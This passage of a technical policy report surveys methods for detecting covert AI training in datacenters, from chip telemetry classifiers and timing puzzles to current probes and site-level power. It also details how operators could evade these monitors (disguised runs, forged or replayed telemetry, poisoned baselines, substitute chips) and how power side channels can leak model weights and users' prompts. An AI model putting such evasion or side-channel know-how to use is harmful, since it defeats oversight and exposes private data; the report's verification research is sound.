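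Other features measure how regularly the readings repeat. Autocorrelation compares a counter with its values 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier and is high if the pattern repeats at that interval. A Fourier transform splits the power draw into regular cycles. Training should produce such a cycle because it repeatedly computes gradients and updates weights, while users send inference requests at irregular times. However, one reading a second can only resolve cycles longer than two seconds. A small model may go through several training steps in that time, in which case its cycle blurs or shows up as a false, slower one.

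The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Random forests also did best in the comparison of seven algorithms on seismic events. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount. Each tree learns from a different random sample of windows, and each test is chosen from a random handful of features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. Averaging their outputs gives a probability of training. Boosted trees, a related method, were almost as accurate (98.1 percent against 98.2), but logistic regression, which just adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8 percent, so the features evidently have to be considered in combination.

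For actual monitoring, Rahman and Tajdari use two forests. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The second then separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. With those levels, it might learn the wattage of particular chips, and someone could evade detection by matching the usual wattage of inference.

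They also tested whether levels alone could distinguish training from other work. On an H100 they ran 286 set-ups that weren't training and measured each one's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of these, 101 (35 percent) fell within the range of training. Language models came close to training while processing a prompt, because the chip handles all the prompt's tokens at once. The models looked quite different while generating an answer, when the chip produces one token at a time and mostly waits for memory. A service that reads long documents and writes short summaries therefore looks more like training than a chatbot that writes long replies.

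Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15 percent with 5-second windows and between 98.2 and 99 percent with windows of 15 seconds or more. The five readings in a 5-second window are too few to show a slow rhythm, so the accuracy in these tests probably came mostly from the levels of the readings and their second-to-second fluctuations.

### What the tests found

The dataset has 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, from a laptop chip to the datacenter B200. Training accounts for 867 runs, inference for 352 and other work for 185, including 34 recordings of idle chips. The training runs range from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs, nearly half.

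The detector classified 98.2 percent of the windows in this pooled collection correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the rest. How much those false alarms matter for a whole site depends on how the verifier combines thousands of verdicts. These figures include disguises that the detector had seen in its training data, and it did much worse against some that it hadn't.

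The researchers kept all the windows from a run together, so the detector never saw part of a run it was tested on. But the collection has only 162 distinct workloads, with about nine runs of each, so the detector had usually seen the same job in another run. In this test, it made no mistakes on undisguised runs. When the researchers left out a whole workload instead, a detector trained on the other undisguised workloads averaged 97.6 percent. This figure is more relevant to a verifier, who will keep encountering programs that nobody has labelled.

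The detector also worked on chip models left out of its training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the nine models and tested it on the ninth, it scored 100 percent on every model except the B200, where it scored 99.8 percent (the paper also gives this figure as 99.4). But it needed to train on a variety of chips. Detectors trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on datacenter chips, while those trained on one datacenter chip mostly scored above 90 percent on another. The test was also easier than it sounds, because every datacenter chip had a relative of the same generation in the training data. The detector would be harder to extend to a new generation, such as Rubin, or to chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs or Huawei's processors, which supply different counters.

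A bigger weakness is that no machine in the experiments had more than eight chips, whereas a run at the 10^26 line might use 100,000, spread over thousands of networked machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to spot because their chips have to communicate so much. They report that the detector had learned to recognise the traffic of multi-chip training over NVLink, the fast connection between chips in one machine. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the detector can only have picked up that traffic through its effects on those counters.

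The 1,404 runs were also short, taking about 65 hours in total, or just under three minutes each on average. Some of the features describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds of a run, so a verifier who arrives in the third week of a real run could not measure them.

The choice of permitted work matters even more for the false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test inference for many users at once, which is the main business of a commercial AI datacenter. Their breakdown of training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most resembles inference. Their 3.06 percent false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the permitted work they tested, and nobody has yet measured the rate for a busy commercial datacenter.

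### Does energy give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to beat the other features, because training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. But none of the nine counters measures how many tokens the chip has processed, so the detector can't calculate energy per token.

The detector's design confirms this. Rahman and Tajdari responded to one round of disguises by adding a feature for cumulative energy, but over a window of fixed length that is only the average power multiplied by the length. The forest that separates training from inference never receives the average power, because they removed the levels from its inputs, so it doesn't rely on the threefold difference between the two.

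Counting tokens wouldn't be enough to tell training from inference either. The ratio compares a training step with a forward pass over the same batch of text, which is how a chip reads a prompt. Generating text is much less efficient. If a chip runs at a tenth of the useful speed when generating text as it does in training, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, it takes more than three times as long to generate a token as to train on one. At similar power, inference would then use more energy per token than training.

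Inference often draws less power than training in practice. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements of this difference from Microsoft's Azure datacenters. The difference is a useful clue, but it probably comes from waiting for memory during text generation, not from training's backward pass, so it would shrink at a site that mostly processes long prompts.

The energy argument does set a minimum on the electricity that a hidden run needs. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes the 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds worked out earlier, so the chips alone would use up to about 49 gigawatt-hours. Nobody can hide that much energy use in a small building. In a large one, a verifier who knew how many tokens the operator had served might notice energy use that those tokens didn't account for. The surplus would show that the chips had done undeclared work, though not that the work was training.

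### Finer counters

NVIDIA's chips can provide far more detail than the nine counters. The company's Data Center GPU Manager, a more advanced monitoring tool, can report NVLink traffic and the activity of the tensor cores, which multiply matrices. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, counts the operations in each small program, or kernel, that the chip runs.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the profiler to check whether a company is serving a model of the size it claims. The number of operations in a matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions, so the counts limit how big the model can be. To test a claim that a model is at least a certain size, WAVE searches for a smaller model that would produce the same counts. If it finds one, the claim may be false. The published code (sept-usc's *Wave*) also includes an attack in which the operator splits large matrix multiplications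 into smaller ones to make a model look smaller than it is. The method was tested on two consumer chips and an H100.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. That figure isn't comparable with their own 98 percent, because WAVE doesn't separate training from inference. They also put the slowdown from profiling at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a profiled job takes 13 to 54 times as long. No datacenter could run that way all the time, but occasional checks might be practical. Profiling one minute of work a day would take 12 to 53 extra minutes of a chip's time. The treaty would need to ensure that the operator couldn't switch to permitted work when the profiler started.

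### Puzzles that a busy chip answers late

An operator who controls the software that reports the counters can forge fine-grained ones as easily as coarse ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't use the counters. A verifier sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and times the reply. A chip that is also running an AI model has less spare capacity, so it takes longer to answer.

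The experiment used three timed puzzles. In the first, the chip searches for an input whose hash (a scrambled digest) falls below a target, as in cryptocurrency mining. In the second, it squares large numbers many times in sequence, which extra processors can't speed up. In the third, it multiplies large matrices, which occupies the same tensor cores that AI models use, and the verifier can check the product with little computation. The table gives the average response time in seconds while the chip was otherwise idle and while it was running language models of increasing size.

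| Puzzle | Chip | Idle | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Qwen2.5-72B (48 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | T4 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 51.6 | not tested |
| Repeated squaring | T4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The delays are large, but some puzzles give a clear answer faster than others. Solving times for a hash search vary widely because they depend on luck, and even an average of 25 answers has an error of about 20 percent. Repeated squaring took nearly the same time on every attempt, but it is sensitive to only part of the chip. Llama-2, which took up 12 GB, delayed the squaring less than the 9 GB Qwen model did, possibly because Llama-2 relied more on the tensor cores.

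Their fourth test concerns memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data that the operator can't compress, and at unpredictable moments asks for a hash that requires reading it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the answer comes more than 350 milliseconds late. The 48 GB Qwen model didn't fit beside the 60 GB on a 96 GB chip, so the delay revealed it. Unlike the puzzles, this test uses hardly any power and hardly slows the chip between challenges, but it ties up most of the memory.

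These tests show that a chip is busy, but not that it is training. The experiments ran models only for inference. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for an alarm and measured no false-alarm rate. The memory test seems most useful for chips that an operator has agreed to leave idle, because it would interrupt no permitted work and any long delay would be suspicious.

An operator with spare chips could get around the puzzles by having an idle H100 answer for a busy one. Monfared and colleagues can recognise the model of the chip that answers, from tiny differences in how it rounds numbers, but not the individual chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a method that might close this gap. It measures how long each of a chip's compute blocks takes to reach each region of memory, and the resulting pattern identifies the physical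 chip. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the timings typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The pattern doesn't show what the chip is computing.

### Why the readings can't yet be trusted

An operator who owns the site also controls the computers that read the counters. Monfared and colleagues point out that the owner can reset, forge or suppress the counters, even on an H100. For example, the owner could send the verifier last month's readings from a chatbot service.

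Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that their results depend on:

- A protected read path would carry the counter values from the chip to the monitoring program without passing through any software that the owner can change.
- Signed telemetry would stop the owner from substituting other readings on the way to the verifier. The chip would sign each batch with a secret key built into it, and would include a fresh random number from the verifier so that old readings couldn't pass as new.
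- Secure boot would ensure that the computer starts only the approved monitoring program, and not a copy that labels everything inference.

Much of the necessary technology already exists. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's owner can't normally look into. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads and keeps a record that later software can't rewrite. It signs the record with a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. A remote verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this procedure, called remote attestation, to convince customers that their AI services can't read private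 messages, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it. Gloria Z hopes that treaty verification could build on the same products.

Attestation proves which software started, however, and the verifier still has to trust the hardware that signs. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas on Intel's and AMD's processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite a cheap attack on NVIDIA's version. NVIDIA does not claim that its design resists advanced physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a cloud customer, but a state with the chips in its own building has the time and skilled engineers to attack them.

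Trusting the hardware also means trusting its maker. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service can check an NVIDIA chip locally but still needs reference values from NVIDIA's own service. In a treaty between the United States and China, China would have to accept an American company's word about what an untampered chip looks like, and the United States would face the same problem with Huawei's chips.

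Another approach doesn't rely on the chip's counters. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposes that operators commit in advance to records of their work. The verifier then picks random samples from these records and recomputes them on separate machines. The records are meant to attribute each forward pass to a particular piece of hardware and time, which would allow the verifier to tell inference from training. However, the verifier would need access to the actual computation, which the counters were supposed to make unnecessary.

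### What chip makers have shipped

NVIDIA has released part of a monitoring system for commercial reasons. In May 2026 it launched Fleet Intelligence, a free service that monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin datacenter chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). As NVIDIA describes it, a small program on the host computer streams telemetry to a cloud service, and remote attestation checks the integrity of the chips. The program uses the Data Center GPU Manager, so it could in principle collect richer readings than Rahman and Tajdari used.

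Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the service became compulsory at the end of November for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. To stop smuggling, these companies must use it to prove where their chips are. The rule doesn't cover every large operator, and checking a chip's location is much simpler than identifying its workload.

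A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, wrote in March 2026 that such mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's staff had privately assured him they could do the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. In November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

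Fleet Intelligence runs on the host, which matters for a training ban. Its attestation can show that a chip is genuine and in an approved state, but the chip does not sign every power reading. An owner trying to hide a training run could therefore still tamper with the telemetry before it left the building.

### A public archive of labelled telemetry

A recent proposal would collect better data first and leave the trust problem for later. Large AI companies have clusters of the right size but probably won't publish what their chips were doing, while independent researchers can label their experiments but have few chips. Publicly funded projects that train open models have both the scale and a reason to share. The work would start in Switzerland, where the Swiss AI initiative trains its open model, Apertus, on Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. The project would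 publish the full counters from real runs with a description of each job, and other countries' public clusters would add theirs. Researchers could later add network, power and electromagnetic measurements.

The model for this is Galmon, a volunteer network that tracks Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Volunteers built it within about two months of a week-long Galileo outage in July 2019, when official channels gave out little information. One weakness of the analogy, acknowledged in the proposal, is that satellites broadcast to everyone, while telemetry leaves a datacenter only if the operator sends it. The operators who volunteer would also be the ones nobody worries about, and a company might cite its participation to avoid real inspection.

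Even so, the archive would address the largest gap in Rahman and Tajdari's evidence, which is the jump from eight chips to thousands. It could include long runs, with their crashes and restarts, and ordinary use by many people at once. The verifier could calibrate a detector on these known examples. But an evader could also download the archive, build a copy of the detector and practise against it. When Rahman and Tajdari gave an evader that kind of knowledge, their improved detector caught only 43 to 87 percent of the disguises that were new to it.

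## Measuring a chip's power draw from outside

A verifier can clamp its own sensor around the cable that feeds the chip, so it does not have to rely on counters that the operator might forge. The operator can still change what the chip does, but every calculation draws current, and the readings go straight to the verifier's equipment.

### A coil round the supply cable

The published experiments use a Rogowski coil, a loop of finely wound wire that clips around a cable without cutting it. A change in the cable's current changes the magnetic field around it, which induces a small voltage in the coil. That voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so the probe's electronics add it up over time to recover the current. The coil must enclose only the positive wires, because the current returning through the other wires would cancel the field.

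Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped such a probe around the auxiliary power cables of an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a datacenter chip on a plug-in card. The probe outputs 50 millivolts per amp, so at the usual 12 volts a swing of 120 watts changes the output by half a volt. A digitiser took nearly ten million readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari took one a second from the chip's own counters.

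The coil gives no signal for steady current and loses most changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it records the ripple in the supply current but not its overall level.

### Seventeen language models on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 cover seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each recorded ten times in each of four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before each update. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and sitting idle. Gargiulo and Kulp published all the recordings, along with 680 more of training that they had disguised in four ways.

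They reduced each recording to 30 features. Most describe how the signal's power is spread across frequency bands, and the rest describe its rhythm, such as how often quiet spells occur. None depends on the signal's absolute strength. The features go into two random forests in sequence, arranged like Rahman and Tajdari's.

The detector classified 97 percent of recordings correctly on models that the researchers had left out when building it. They also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which gives small classes the same weight as large ones. For one class, precision is the share of recordings with that label that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's recordings that get the label. Then

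F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the macro average is the mean over the three classes. Training makes up 55 percent of the recordings, so a detector that labelled everything as training would have an accuracy of 55 percent but a macro-averaged F1 of only 0.24. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector scored 0.955.

The inference recordings contain only forward passes over blocks of text the same size as the training batches. This makes the test hard in one respect, because reading prompts looks much like training. But the recordings contain no text generation or requests from real users, and each job ran in a continuous loop, so no recording mixes two activities.

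### Why the optimizer update stands out

The forward and backward passes keep the chip's multiplying circuits busy. Most of the models were trained on 4,096 tokens at a time, which at 6 FLOP per weight per token is about 25,000 operations per weight. The optimizer update then performs only about a dozen operations per weight. According to *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a standard update also moves about 16 bytes per weight to or from memory, because it needs the gradient, the weight and two running averages of past gradients.

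Memory speed therefore limits how fast the optimizer update runs. For a model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bytes each, the update moves 128 gigabytes. Kukreja and colleagues measured an H200's memory at up to 4,252 gigabytes a second, and a standard optimizer reached 61 percent of that, so the update takes about 50 milliseconds. During the update, the chip does about 2 trillion operations a second, compared with an average of 185 trillion over the whole training step in their measurements. Most of the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data, so the current becomes much quieter.

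Gargiulo and Kulp measure this dip by calculating the strength of the ripple in half-millisecond slices, smoothing it over 20 milliseconds, and comparing the lowest point with the median for the recording. In LoRA training mixed with decoy inference, the ripple typically fell by about two-thirds during the update. An idle chip is quiet too, but its remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz, whereas more than half the signal remaining during an update lies below 10 kHz. Inference has no update, so a single dip of this kind is evidence of training even in a recording that is otherwise all inference.

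However, the dip depends on how training software is normally written. Kukreja and colleagues describe a method that updates each small block of weights during the backward pass, so that a single chip has no separate update phase. The method trained an 8-billion-weight model about 22 percent faster than a well-optimised standard version did. An operator might adopt it just to save money and lose much of the dip as a side effect. When many chips share a run, they must combine their gradients before updating, so some of the pattern might remain. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't record training of this kind.

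### Why a slow sensor is enough

Almost all of the signal lies below 20 kHz. Higher frequencies carry about 0.4 percent of the signal's power in the forward pass, the backward pass and inference, and 1.5 percent in the update. The phases differ most below 200 Hz, which fits the timing of the work. A forward pass of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model lasts very roughly a fifth of a second and goes through 40 layers, so the chip starts a new layer about every 5 milliseconds, or 200 times a second. Capacitors and voltage regulators on the card probably smooth out much of the faster variation before it reaches the cable.

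Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the test after discarding readings to imitate slower sensors.

| Readings a second | Highest frequency captured | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.77 million | 4.9 MHz | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 305,000 | 153 kHz | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The slowest rate did better than the next slowest, so differences of a couple of points may be chance. The slowest rate is slightly below that of ordinary digital audio, which cheap converters handle easily. At two bytes per reading, it also produces a manageable 6.6 gigabytes per chip per day, compared with 1.7 terabytes at the fastest rate.

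Even a cheap sensor needs a filter in front of it to remove frequencies too high for its sampling rate, which would otherwise show up as false lower ones. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took 200,000 readings a second without a filter. The false signal was negligible during training, but on an idle chip it could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one.

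### Other chips and missing current

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip of one type. Kimpson came closest to replicating their work, using the same type of chip hosted by the same company. Kimpson rebuilt their detector from their published recordings, with fewer features and a lower sampling rate, and its accuracy on those recordings was 91 percent instead of 97. On new recordings of a much smaller model, the rebuilt detector flagged all of the undisguised training, none of the text generation and 2.4 percent of the prompt-reading. A version also trained on recordings of the disguised training flagged all of the prompt-reading, so making the detector harder to evade produced false alarms on lawful work.

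Evidence from other chips comes only from their built-in sensors. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected ten power readings a second from 1,788 fine-tuning runs on four types of NVIDIA chip and 405 serving runs on three. Training has the same sequence of phases on each type, but the H100 and H200 go through them faster and more regularly than older chips, with steeper changes in power. A detector tuned to one chip's timing may therefore need recalibrating for another. The paper also found that serving can follow a regular cycle. If a service handles a fixed number of requests at once and they start together, they tend to finish together, and the next batch repeats the cycle. A regular cycle alone is therefore weak evidence of training.

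Results at rack and site level so far come from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that takes only about 20 readings a second and measures the power of many jobs at once.

Five-second windows also limit the method. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained a complete update, but a run whose updates took longer would produce some windows without one. The probe misses any current the card draws through its slot on the circuit board.

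Because the coil can't measure steady current, it can't show how much energy a chip has used either. A different meter could, but energy is a poor guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, put a limit on the number of operations that an operator could hide from a perfect power meter:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden

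Here C is the number of operations the operator declares, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could take, ΔE is the uncertainty about fans and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. The range between r_low and r_high is wide because energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. If a declared operation could take between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one 0.5, the operator could run the declared work at 1 unit per operation and hide one operation for every one declared, provided the chip had time for both.

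On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared number format, so the meter rules out almost nothing. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. One schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy at a level consistent with permitted work. The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts the strictest additional rules.

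### Matching a chip to its own baseline

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector tests whether a signal looks like training, whereas Scher and Thiergart proposed checking whether it looks like work that inspectors have already approved. An inspector with temporary access to the code watches the operator run its most common permitted jobs and records their power draw, network activity and other outside measurements as a baseline. Later the inspector checks only the measurements, and asks to review the code again if they depart from the baseline or if the jobs change substantially. Scher and Thiergart think a state might evade an ordinary classifier just by accepting 20 percent slower training, but that to match the baseline, its hidden training would have to look like one particular approved job.

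The idea resembles outlier detection in seismology, but a treaty could make outliers easier to detect by requiring the operator to declare every kind of work in advance.

Kimpson tested baseline matching with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work consisted of idling and using one model with 168 million weights to read prompts and generate text. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each recording is separated from the rest. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate, so they get a higher score. Kimpson trained the forest only on declared work and used separate recordings of declared work to set the threshold for a suspicious score. The system raised an alarm when three of five successive windows scored above that threshold.

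The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, including training disguised in five ways, without having learned from any example of training. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among text generation. The monitor detected them all, with a typical delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that, so the result is little evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a busy service.

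The check depended heavily on what the approved recordings contained.

| Approved recordings | Hidden episodes | Alarms on approved work |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, prompt-reading and idle | All 188 caught | One |
| Generation only | 164 of 188 began with the alarm already on | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generation to train the forest, generation and idle to set the alarm level | All 188 missed | None |

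When Kimpson left idle time out altogether, the constant alarms made the mistake obvious. In the last row, the forest was fitted without idle windows, so it gave them very high scores, which pushed the alarm threshold above the scores of AI training. Training then set off no alarm, and the verifier had no sign that anything was wrong.

A dishonest operator could cause the same failure on purpose. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the check stopped flagging a run in which training shared the chip with inference. A verifier could test for this by running training that resembles approved work as closely as a disguised run would, and seeing whether the alarm sounds. Ordinary training would not reveal the problem, because it would still have set off the alarm in this case.

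Baselines also drift. A rougher check using a baseline from about four minutes of generation flagged 11 percent of the rest of the same run and 29 percent of generation on other days. Kimpson recommends recording baselines over several sessions. The verifier would also have to record every kind of work an operator declares, which could be a lot of recording for a company that serves many models and changes them often. Kimpson didn't test how well the check works with a longer list.

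An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

### Access, seals and leaked secrets

Someone has to install each sensor inside the operator's building. Baker and colleagues estimate that a small margin of error might require one sensor for every datacenter chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

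The verifier must then keep the operator from moving or altering the probes. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures, with inspectors opening a random sample. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a seal of clear resin full of reflective particles, with the particles' random pattern kept on file by inspectors. If the operator has tampered with a fraction p of the devices and inspectors always recognise tampering, checking n devices at random finds at least one altered device with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 5 percent are altered, 60 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

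The operator has reason to distrust the probes too, since a hostile verifier could build spying equipment into them. Baker and colleagues propose using simple designs that both sides have examined, having the operator scan the probes and occasionally take them apart, and keeping them off the internet.

A probe might collect secrets even if its operators don't intend it to. Researchers showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU can reveal the architecture of the model it runs, as Kimpson and colleagues recount. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extracted model parameters from a GPU's tensor cores with sensors close to the chip, and detected leaking radiation a metre away through glass. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), however, argues that extracting weights from power measurements is harder than people think.

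Kulp, who co-wrote the study of the H200, also leads a project that uses similar equipment to try to steal prompts, answers and weights, according to the page *Gabriel Kulp* from MATS, a research-training programme. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. An attacker who can tell from the power signal which experts ran may be able to guess the tokens. At a commercial datacenter, those tokens would include customers' private conversations.

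The verifier could limit the risk by collecting less. Detection still works at 38,000 readings a second, so a sealed device could filter out the higher frequencies, analyse the rest on site and send out only its verdicts. But differences between experts might also show up at low frequencies. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested how much of a model's design or its users' text would remain in the filtered signal.

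## Power and heat of a whole datacenter

Clamping a sensor to every chip could take millions of devices. A verifier could much more easily put one meter on the cable that feeds the whole site, and the grid company may already have one there. That meter can't measure each chip separately, but it might still detect a large training run, because the run makes thousands of chips raise and lower their power draw at the same moments.

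### Why a training run makes the whole site swing

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect using production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Chips draw close to their full rated power while they calculate gradients, but can drop almost to idle power while they exchange those gradients before each update. Power dips for longer when the run stops to save a copy of the model.

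*EasyRider* (2026) puts the fall in an H100's power draw at 80 percent within milliseconds, or 560 of its 700 watts. Across 50,000 chips, that would be 28 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training its 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model made the datacenter's power fluctuate by tens of megawatts.

How far power dips between steps depends on the model and the software. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024) reports tests on single servers at Microsoft's Azure cloud in which power fell to 75 percent of the chips' rating for one language model, 50 percent for another, and the idle level of 20 percent for a third. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average fall of 30 percent when they model the effect on the grid.

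These dips matter at the scale of a site because they coincide. If N chips vary independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, and the total varies only √N times as much as one chip. If they vary together, the total varies N times as much, which for 10,000 chips is 100 times more than if they varied independently. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the synchronized case on a small scale. In power readings taken ten times a second from H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, the variation in both training jobs tested grew in direct proportion to the number of servers, up to 16.

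The swings are slow enough for ordinary instruments to follow. In Choukse and colleagues' recording of a large run, most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). In the US national laboratory report *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) give 0.1 to 1 Hz for the cycle of training steps, or one step every 1 to 10 seconds, and say that faster changes within the computing phase can reach 5 to 59 Hz.

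Choukse and colleagues' recording is limited evidence because it lasts a few minutes, gives power as a fraction of the maximum instead of in watts, and shows the power drawn by the chips, not the power measured at the site's meter. A run on a tenth of a site's chips would also change the site's total power by only about a tenth as much as a run on all of them.

### What inference looks like at the same scale

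A chatbot's server draws a burst of power while it processes a prompt, usually for less than a second, then a lower, steadier amount while it generates the answer. The bursts on different servers don't line up because requests arrive at different times, according to *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Azure study. The published version gives figures from Azure's production clusters.

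| | Training | Inference for live users |
|---|---|---|
| Highest power, as a share of the power reserved for the equipment | 97% | 79% |
| Largest change within 2 seconds, as a share of the same | 37.5% | 9% |
| Pattern | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term changes |

These figures are for rows of racks. The gap could be wider at a whole site, because adding up more rows further smooths the power draw of inference but not that of a training run that spans them all. The instruments also measured each row's power only once every two seconds. They would have missed much of the variation in a run with one-second steps, so 37.5 percent may be an underestimate.

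Newer measurements by Vercellino and colleagues partly match this. A server running a 70-billion-weight model levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts once it received 25 prompts a second. That is about 80 percent of its rating, close to Azure's 79 percent. Sixteen servers training an image model swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, a range equal to 64 percent of their combined rating. But the biggest swings came when the software paused training to generate test images, not from the exchange of gradients. An inference service that generated images in synchronized batches might produce similar swings.

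The level of power was a worse guide to whether a site was training than it was at Azure. When the researchers used their measurements to simulate a 10 MW site running training and fine-tuning jobs, its power never rose above about 73 percent of the rating, because none of the jobs kept the chips fully busy. Their simulated inference site reached 80 percent. The simulations advance in one-minute steps, which are too coarse to check Azure's two-second figures.

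Reinforcement learning falls between the two patterns. Power draw would swing from step to step only in the chips that perform the updates, not in those that generate attempts. If all the generating chips had to wait for new weights before starting again, the site's power draw might follow a slower cycle, as long as a round of attempts.

### Is there still a daily cycle?

People use chatbots mostly when they are awake, so an inference site should be busier by day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW inference site using the timing of real Azure requests, and its power draw rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. The daily cycle largely disappeared when they raised average use to 80 percent, because the servers were full for much of the day.

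AI agents and batch jobs would push real sites toward a flat load. An agent can keep working after its user has gone to bed, and an operator can save work that isn't urgent for the night. Azure's figures come from a service for live users, so they are weak evidence about either kind of work. It is therefore uncertain how far agents and batch jobs have flattened the daily cycle, but a verifier shouldn't treat a flat load as a sign of training.

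A daily cycle doesn't prove that a site runs inference either. The simulated training and fine-tuning site had one too, because researchers submit more jobs during the working day. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares the two kinds of site by load factor, the average power divided by the peak, and gives 98.7 percent for training and 92.3 percent for inference. Those numbers come from a tool that generates typical load shapes, so they are engineers' expectations rather than measurements. Even if they are right, the difference is small enough that an operator could remove it by running extra batch work at night.

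### Reading the swings from the grid

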